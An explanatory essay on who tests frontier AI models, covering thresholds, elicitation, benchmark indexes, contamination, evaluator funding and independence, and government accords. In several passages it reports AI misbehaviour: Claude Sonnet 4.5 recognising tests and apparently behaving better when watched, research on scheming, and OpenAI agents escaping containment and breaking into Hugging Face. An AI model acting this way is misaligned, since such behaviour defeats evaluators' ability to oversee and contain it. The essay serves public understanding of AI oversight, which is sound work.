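# Who Writes the Tests for Frontier AI: The Power and Accountability of Evaluators

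## Who tests frontier AI and what the work consists of

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether their safeguards work. The companies that build the models test them, as do a small number of outside organisations, including nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. The results are used in public rankings, in the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and in decisions about whether to release a model, hold it back or add protections first. Few people outside the industry paid attention to this young field until the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies, and then the US president, made outside evaluators part of their plans for keeping the technology safe.

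### One test, six jobs

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether its newly trained model would help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Virologists write 200 questions about laboratory problems, each with a marking guide. Other virologists take the test and average 40 percent. The company decides that if the model scores at least 50 percent, it will add safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

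An *evaluation* is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, say 200, that people run on many models with the same marking rule in order to compare them. MMLU, perhaps the most popular benchmark of its day, had about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from philosophy to medicine, as Time reported in 2024. A *threshold* is the result at which a consequence follows, such as a score of 50 percent. A *frontier model* is one that is among the most capable of its time. Evaluators concentrate on these models because nobody yet knows what they can do.

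Six separate jobs sit inside this small story, and different people could do each of them.

Someone has to *write the test*. The virologists could have set multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark easily, or open questions, which give a fuller picture but need a marking guide precise enough for another AI model to apply. They also had to decide what kind of user the prompts should imitate. The rule of thumb in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) is to start from a specific path to harm and build the test around it. If the concern is misuse by a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's. The harmful act itself is often too dangerous to test, so evaluators use a harmless substitute and have to show that it is a good one.

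A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator runs the test. Suppose a company's staff put 200 questions to a model and it gets 94 right, or 47 percent. An outside evaluator then gives the model a search tool and better instructions, and it gets 108 right, or 54 percent. Neither side has made a mistake. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it can include training the model further or bypassing its safeguards. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a determined user would get from a system.

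Automated tests, such as question sets, are the quickest of the three tiers of testing the institute described. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The middle tier takes another week or two and adds human effort, including some *red-teaming*, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. The deepest tier can take several weeks and may include an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

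NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model for biology risks before release, cut the scope of its assessment, and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Four days is about enough for the institute's lightest tier.

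*Setting the threshold* is a separate job because nothing in biology makes 50 percent the right number. The company could have picked 40 percent, which was the virologists' own average, or ignored the question set and waited for an uplift study. The AI Security Institute wanted evaluators to define in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. This matters in the invented case, where the company's run falls just below the threshold and the outsider's just above.

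Now suppose the company's biologists find that the answer key is wrong for 12 of the 108 questions the model supposedly got right. Somebody has to decide what to do with those questions. If they stay in the test and count as wrong answers, the model scores 96 out of 200, or 48 percent, and the result has no consequence. If they are removed, it scores 96 out of 188, or 51 percent, and the company must add safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, director of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Time that large test sets sometimes contain wrongly labelled answers, so a perfect score is often impossible.

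The next step is *deciding what follows*. A company might release the model with refusals built in, postpone the release, publish the worrying result and release the model anyway, or do nothing. The choice depends on things no biology test measures, such as what competitors are about to release and how much a delay would cost.

The last job is *checking the evaluators*, which means finding out whether their questions measured the intended danger, whether they had enough time and access, whether they had a stake in the answer, and whether they reported everything they found. At present, evaluators mostly check one another. In July 2025 the UK institute published a critique of tests for "scheming" (AI models pursuing hidden aims). According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute argued that many of these tests relied on anecdote and lacked hypotheses and control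 conditions. No one was required to act on the critique.

### The organisations

Developers do the widest range of these jobs. They write tests, run them, and publish the results in a document called a system card. They also set their own thresholds and decide how to act on the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires it to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. According to NPR, no law anywhere required a company to bring in an outside evaluator as of the end of September 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers do so.

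METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, is the best known of the outsiders. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it alone in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral party should be developing such tests. It had 20 employees by March 2024, when Time profiled it, and Chris Painter, then its policy director, admitted that "the evals are not ready." METR focuses on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and on whether their developers could lose control of them. It writes and runs tests, often before a model's release. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the group gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

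METR has also influenced thresholds. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. METR is a nonprofit with no authority over companies and no say in whether they release a model, but it helped shape the rules they now apply to themselves.

METR's funding has grown quickly from a low base. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The increase is large, though the figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years and the 2024 figure is one year's total from a tax filing. METR remains small next to the companies it examines, which have raised tens of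 billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models free of charge.

Apollo Research and Transluce usually appear alongside METR. Apollo looks mainly at models' tendencies, including deception. Apollo and the UK institute were the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Both found, as did Anthropic's own staff, that the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising a test and seemed to behave better when it did. It remarked on being tested, or refused to go on, about 13 percent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This is a problem for the whole field, because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass. Transluce, a research nonprofit, works on checking evaluators. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum,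 an industry group. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how SecureBio's four days became public.

Commercial firms do more of the ranking. Artificial Analysis runs a common set of benchmarks on models from many companies and publishes the scores. Scale AI, which became known for preparing training data, also builds benchmarks and publishes rankings. Vals AI tests models on the tasks of particular industries; it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, its chief executive told CNBC. These firms set no safety thresholds, but buyers and journalists use their rankings to see which model is ahead. The firms also have to keep writing new tests, because models become too capable for the old ones. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep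 up* (July 2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp described a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Amin Karbasi of Cisco said in the same article that when every model scores 95 percent, the companies may simply be training on the benchmark.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that he estimates a few dozen organisations worldwide test frontier AI.

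Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, writes and runs tests before and after release, gives away the software it uses for them, and has worked on thresholds. It has no power to block a release, and in 2024 it considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and, under that name, planned joint testing with the British institute. In August 2026 the US government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish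 the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests for or where it sets its thresholds.

### September 2026

The immediate cause of the evaluators' new prominence was an accident during testing. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write up what had happened. METR, which took no payment for the work, published the findings in late August.

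On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down. His first proposal was that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outsiders, usually called *embedded evaluators*. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the step at once. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, although those supervisors answer to the state and METR does not.

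Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea good and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Within a week, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. Direct payment bears on how independent such evaluators can be. By mid-October, six METR employees also had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level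 access in AI safety push*.

The White House followed on September 29, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that this was a turn for an administration whose officials had been suspicious of the leading evaluators and whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, keep an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive everyone's reports.

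Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended", as quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. In the virus example, the auditor could confirm that the company ran its 200 questions and applied its 50 percent rule. Judging whether those were the right questions or the right rule is a separate task. The accord has the companies meet regularly to work out standards and best practices among themselves.

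The accord also has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out that the text contains no penalties and no rule on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law. Until a legislature does so, a company can choose which evaluators to invite in and decide what to do about their results. Those same evaluators write many of the tests that the public and governments use to judge the company's models.

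## What the frontier is and how tests define it

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time. Someone has to decide which models qualify before anyone can inspect them, and people measure capability in several ways. Legislators mostly count the computation used to train a model. Buyers, journalists and most researchers compare test scores. People who work on safety ask whether a model could help someone do great harm. These measures usually identify the same handful of new models from the same few companies. When they disagree, a model that is on the frontier by one measure can fall outside a rule that relies on another.

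### Compute, scores and danger

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by this formula comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

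Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds. No experiment showed that danger begins at either number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had already used the 10²⁶ figure before any publicly known model had reached it.

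Compute does have practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists, and nobody has to write a test. For such reasons, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but they did not think it should determine by itself what safeguards a model needs.

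Compute is a crude measure of capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion parameters for each token. By the same formula, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, scored about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. Those scores put it at or near the frontier, even though its compute was far below frontier level. Training methods keep improving, so the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which can raise its performance a good deal.

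The AI Act seems to allow for this. It classes a model as risky if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, and the developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The European definition therefore compares models by capability and uses compute as a proxy for test scores.

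Danger differs from rank because it doesn't depend on how other models perform. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one, although it drops down every ranking. The model that is best at mathematics might be fairly harmless, while a small model trained on genetic sequences might be dangerous but useless at almost everything else. This is presumably why Biden's executive order set a separate compute threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

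### Which models the American rules cover

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, attempts to define the frontier by a single dangerous capability. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who join the voluntary scheme can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a compulsory licence.

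Neither a compute figure nor a published score determines which models the order covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A public set of hacking problems would give attackers ideas and developers something to train on, but secrecy means that outsiders cannot tell where this frontier lies.

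What the tests cover matters as much as the secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described the order as part of a shift in federal attention from AI safety toward security threats such as cyberattacks. A model that could coach a beginner through growing a virus, but was only average at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

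Congress has mostly taken the opposite approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan, would cover foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would classify a frontier developer as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). These terms come from the July text, which Trahan has since revised.

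The July bill identifies large developers by compute and money, and would require them to look for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Under the bill, the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, and would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when reviewing it. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, since ordinary companies will start to cross it. But better algorithms may soon let a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations do what once took 10²⁶, and the official could not lower the threshold in response.

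Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill that uses costs and revenue instead of a count of operations. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if an operator offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would exempt a wholly new system until it had a year of sales. It also covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were running on a model that the company had not released.

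State law also draws the boundary partly by revenue, and the boundary is not fully settled. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, borrowed many provisions from the state laws of California, New York and Illinois but added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer itself. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies such policies should cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

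### How a composite score is built

The public mostly learns about the frontier through rankings, and most rankings combine many tests into one number. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in science, and model B scores 60 and 75. The composite is a weighted average, so if coding gets 70 percent of the weight, A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71.

| Weight on coding / science | Model A | Model B |
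|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 71 | 64.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 30 / 70 | 59 | 70.5 |

Neither model changes between rows. A leads whenever coding carries more than about 56 percent of the weight, and B leads otherwise. If one model were better at both subjects, it would lead under any weights, so weights matter most when the leaders are good at different things.

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis is an average of this type. Its fourth version, from January 2026, combined ten tests in four equally weighted groups (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability). Choosing the groups is itself a way of weighting the tests. If the firm had made law and medicine separate groups, models good at those subjects would have ranked higher. The firm also replaces tests that have become too easy, so a score on the index means little without the version number. When the firm moved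 from the third version to the fourth, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a way of combining tests without choosing weights by hand. Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a single underlying capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

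score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score half marks. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. This method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale of its Capabilities Index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

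This method handles weights better than an average does, because nobody has to decide how much a point of coding is worth against a point of science. The result still depends on the choice of tests. The fitted capability is whatever the tests have in common, so if most of them involve mathematics and programming, the number will mostly reflect those skills. A model with one extraordinary, isolated talent would show up more as a poor fit to the curve than as a high score.

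METR's *time horizon* has the advantage of a unit that people understand. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. In simplified form,

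chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *k* of 0.87. It will manage half of the one-hour tasks, about 23 percent of the four-hour tasks, and 80 percent of the tasks that take a person 12 minutes. The horizon is not the time for which the model can work, since it may finish an hour's human work in a few minutes.

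Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which became perhaps the most quoted trend in the field. The length of these horizons depends on who was timed doing the tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to solve a set of real problems from it. Every horizon on such work would be much shorter if it were based on the maintainers' times, although the rate of doubling might not change.

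The time horizon also becomes harder to measure once models can do most of the longest tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because there were too few tasks that the model could not do. Adding longer tasks means paying skilled people to spend days on each one, so measurement gets more expensive just as more people want the results.

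### What developers choose to show

Most people never look up an index. They read a company's announcement, or a journalist's account of it, and the company has picked the tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined how 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, made that choice in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases and found 231. They then sorted the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, and compared this with what the companies said it measured.

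Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent were each reported by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. The most popular, the 2025 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in only 46.8 percent of the announcements studied, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. A reader comparing two announcements will often find few comparable results.

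Developers also described the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents it as a coding test, and 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it did the same. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was written to help researchers study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Developers now use it mainly to measure how clever a model is.

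The benchmarks covered some subjects far more often than others. Ten of the fifteen most popular tested mathematics, at least in part. Among the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, GPQA Diamond covered only physics, chemistry and biology, and 41 percent of Humanity's Last Exam was mathematics. Tests of agents became more common over the year. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, such as whether a model resists instructions hidden in a web page.

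Baack and colleagues also found that 43.9 percent of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0 percent in universities. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, industry's share of authors was 64.5 percent. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they then used to advertise their own models; OpenAI alone had made ten.

They concluded that benchmarks in announcements serve more to support a story about progress than to provide a standard measurement. The evidence on labels fits that conclusion very well, but I would be more careful about applying it to the fragmentation.

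The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, and nobody expects developers to run the same tests on an image generator and a coding model. Companies also run many more tests than they advertise. Baack and colleagues measured only the tests that companies advertise, and left out the longer technical documents, where developers usually report safety results.

Their evidence of a trend toward industry-written tests also has a gap, because it covers only one year of announcements. A company can advertise its own new benchmark the day it is finished, while a university's may take a year to catch on, so some of the apparent rise could come from that delay. One researcher did the sorting and the other two reviewed it. They disclosed that one of the three had previously worked at Google DeepMind.

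### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Governments also want to know where the frontier is. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results using the same kind of statistical model as Epoch. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier, because V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. DeepSeek's own published results had suggested that V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old.

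Both estimates could be honest, because the overall gap depends on how much weight each subject gets. V4 Pro was close to the best American model in mathematics but well behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. CAISI had found a similar pattern in September 2025. The gap then was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. If the gap were 2 points in mathematics and 30 in cybersecurity, the average would be 16 points with equal weights, but 7.6 if mathematics had four-fifths of the weight.

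The small gap in mathematics may be misleading, because a test can't show how much better one model is than another when both score close to 100 percent. A statistical model like Epoch's partly corrects for this by giving such a test little weight when comparing the leaders, but a plain average does not.

CAISI also used some private questions, which strengthens its evaluation because DeepSeek could not have trained on them. A model might do poorly on private questions because its developer had prepared it for the public ones, or equally because the private questions covered skills in which it was already weaker. Distinguishing between these explanations would require private and public versions of the same test.

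American models were ahead or about level in every area in May 2026, so the finding that they led doesn't depend much on which tests were selected, but the eight-month figure does. That figure also compares only released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

### Training for the test

Once a score matters, developers work to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. This can happen innocently, when developers train a model on the kind of question they know is coming. The problem is more serious when the test's own questions and answers end up in the training data, which evaluators call *contamination*. The model can then recite an answer it couldn't have worked out.

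Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public test, and compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models scored as much as 8 percent lower on the new problems, and the drop appeared across whole families of models. The leading models of the day scored nearly as well on the new problems as on the old. So contamination had raised some models' scores, but it did not account for the performance of the best ones.

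Using a test as a target can also produce real ability. If developers compete on tests of long software tasks, they collect data and build training methods for those tasks, and the models get better at them. Developers give less attention to abilities that no popular test measures. A hospital that wants a model to take good notes in Tagalog has to hope that this ability improves along with the others.

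A company wants a high score in a ranking, but it may prefer a low one if the law attaches delays or inspections to high scores. This incentive is weak under Executive Order 14409, because participation is voluntary, but it could become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" of a company's models. To enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would need a scale for measuring it. If the scale were like METR's or Epoch's, the choice of tasks would help determine how fast a company may improve its models.

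### Strong at something nobody tests

An obvious objection is that a model's abilities don't depend on whether anyone tests them. Writing a biology exam doesn't teach a model biology, and leaving biology out of a ranking doesn't remove the danger posed by what a model can do in biology.

The objection is right about capability. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that an OpenAI model got 17.7 percent of a set of arithmetic word problems right, and 78.7 percent when the words "Let's think step by step" were added, with no retraining. The model already had the ability, and published scores were too low until people learned how to bring it out.

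Calling a model "frontier" compares it with other models, and someone has to choose which abilities to compare. Suppose a model is mediocre at coding, mathematics and science but better than any other at persuading people to hand over their savings. No popular ranking includes that skill, so buyers would see a mid-ranked model and competitors would have no reason to copy it. Its developers might learn of the skill only after fraudsters had discovered it.

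This model would not be a covered frontier model under the executive order, because the NSA's benchmarks test hacking ability. Under SB 53 or the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would count as a frontier model if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its scores. The best argument for keeping a compute threshold, crude as it is, is that it can catch a large model with abilities nobody has thought to test. Someone would still have to think of testing the model's powers of persuasion, and the threshold would miss a smaller model with the same ability.

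## Who designs the tests and when a test becomes a standard

*Design authority* is the power to decide what an evaluation covers, how to score it and what counts as harm. Some of these decisions set the framework (which harms matter, what to measure, how to mark answers and how to analyse the results), and others determine the content (the tasks, data and languages).

In the virus example, the virologists who wrote the 200 questions supplied the content. Whoever decided that the danger lay in helping an untrained person, and how many marks to give a half-right answer, set the framework. One of the virologists might believe that half-right answers are the dangerous ones, because a determined beginner could fill the gaps, but even excellent questions would not let her make the score reflect that belief.

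Even someone who makes all these decisions may be unable to run the test, which requires computers, money and access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls control over these resources *infrastructure authority*. In the paper's scheme, evaluators have this authority if they control the resources for as long as the funding lasts and no provider can withdraw them at will.

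### Twelve projects in Africa

Adan and colleagues looked for evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and then discussed their disagreements.

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
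|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Joint multilingual test by safety institutes; Georgia Tech medical test; Barcelona ultrasound study | None in the joint test; not assessed in the other two |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Nobody (no models run) | Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |
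| African team | Partly the African team | InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird speech study; SAfriSenti | High |

The Uhura team controlled the test questions but little else. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on them through the companies' online services, partly using free credits from OpenAI. The team published its results independently, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, the companies could have ended its access, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The translated questions also kept part of the original benchmarks' framework. One of the two, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and translating English misconceptions does not show which falsehoods circulate in Hausa or Zulu.

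Money was not always the obstacle. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, without dedicated funding. They used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. The Barcelona study, which adapted a Spanish ultrasound model to African hospitals, used a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and the paper credits ten African co-authors with collecting images, but all the analysis took place in Spain.

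Adan and colleagues report that teams with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Much of this follows from their definitions, and they acknowledge that the link is partly built in. They rate independence "high" only when a team controls design, execution and publication, and "partial" when it controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone could withdraw. A team with design authority alone could hardly have scored higher. The more informative result is that in five of the twelve projects, an African team designed the work but controlled no infrastructure for testing models.

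One of the two high ratings also depends on a coding choice. Adan and colleagues count a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's free credits as only partly under it. That is reasonable, since a charity with no model to sell has less reason to punish an evaluator for unfavourable results. But grants also run out. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of grant-funded computing for its study and needs another grant to continue.

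The two highly independent teams tested models that they had trained or adapted themselves. None of the 12 projects documents access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a closed one. The developer of a closed frontier model always decides who gets access to it. Under the same coding, even METR, which uses companies' models free of charge, would probably be rated partially independent at best. Adan and colleagues plan to apply their framework to evaluators in rich countries but have not yet done so.

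### Joint tests by governments

To check whether the African pattern simply reflected a shortage of resources, Adan and colleagues also coded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. The February 2025 exercise covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the July 2025 exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

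In February 2025, Singapore's institute ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two models on its own platform, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on that language. By July, Kenya had a larger role, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya had gained authority over content but not over the framework, and it has no right in the published record to rerun its ten tasks on the next model.

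National income does not fully explain this. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the exercises either, while Australia ran its own tests in two. All the models in the pilot and the multilingual test had downloadable weights, so no developer could have refused Kenya access. The institutes had divided the work among themselves.

The division may have affected the quality of the scores. In the agent exercise, the institutes used AI models as automatic markers, which disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model. The markers mostly did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the markers. India had no institute in the network. The earlier exercise fits this explanation less well, because its automatic marker disagreed with people most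 often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, although Japan had co-led the exercise and run its own tests.

The study relies on published documents, which tend to describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records on the institutes' roles are blank. Kenya may have run a model even though no record shows it. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya asked to run models and was refused, or was content to specialise. Kenya's work in the second and third exercises is also counted among the 12 African projects, so the exercises are not a fully independent check on the African findings. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants.

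### Calling a test a standard

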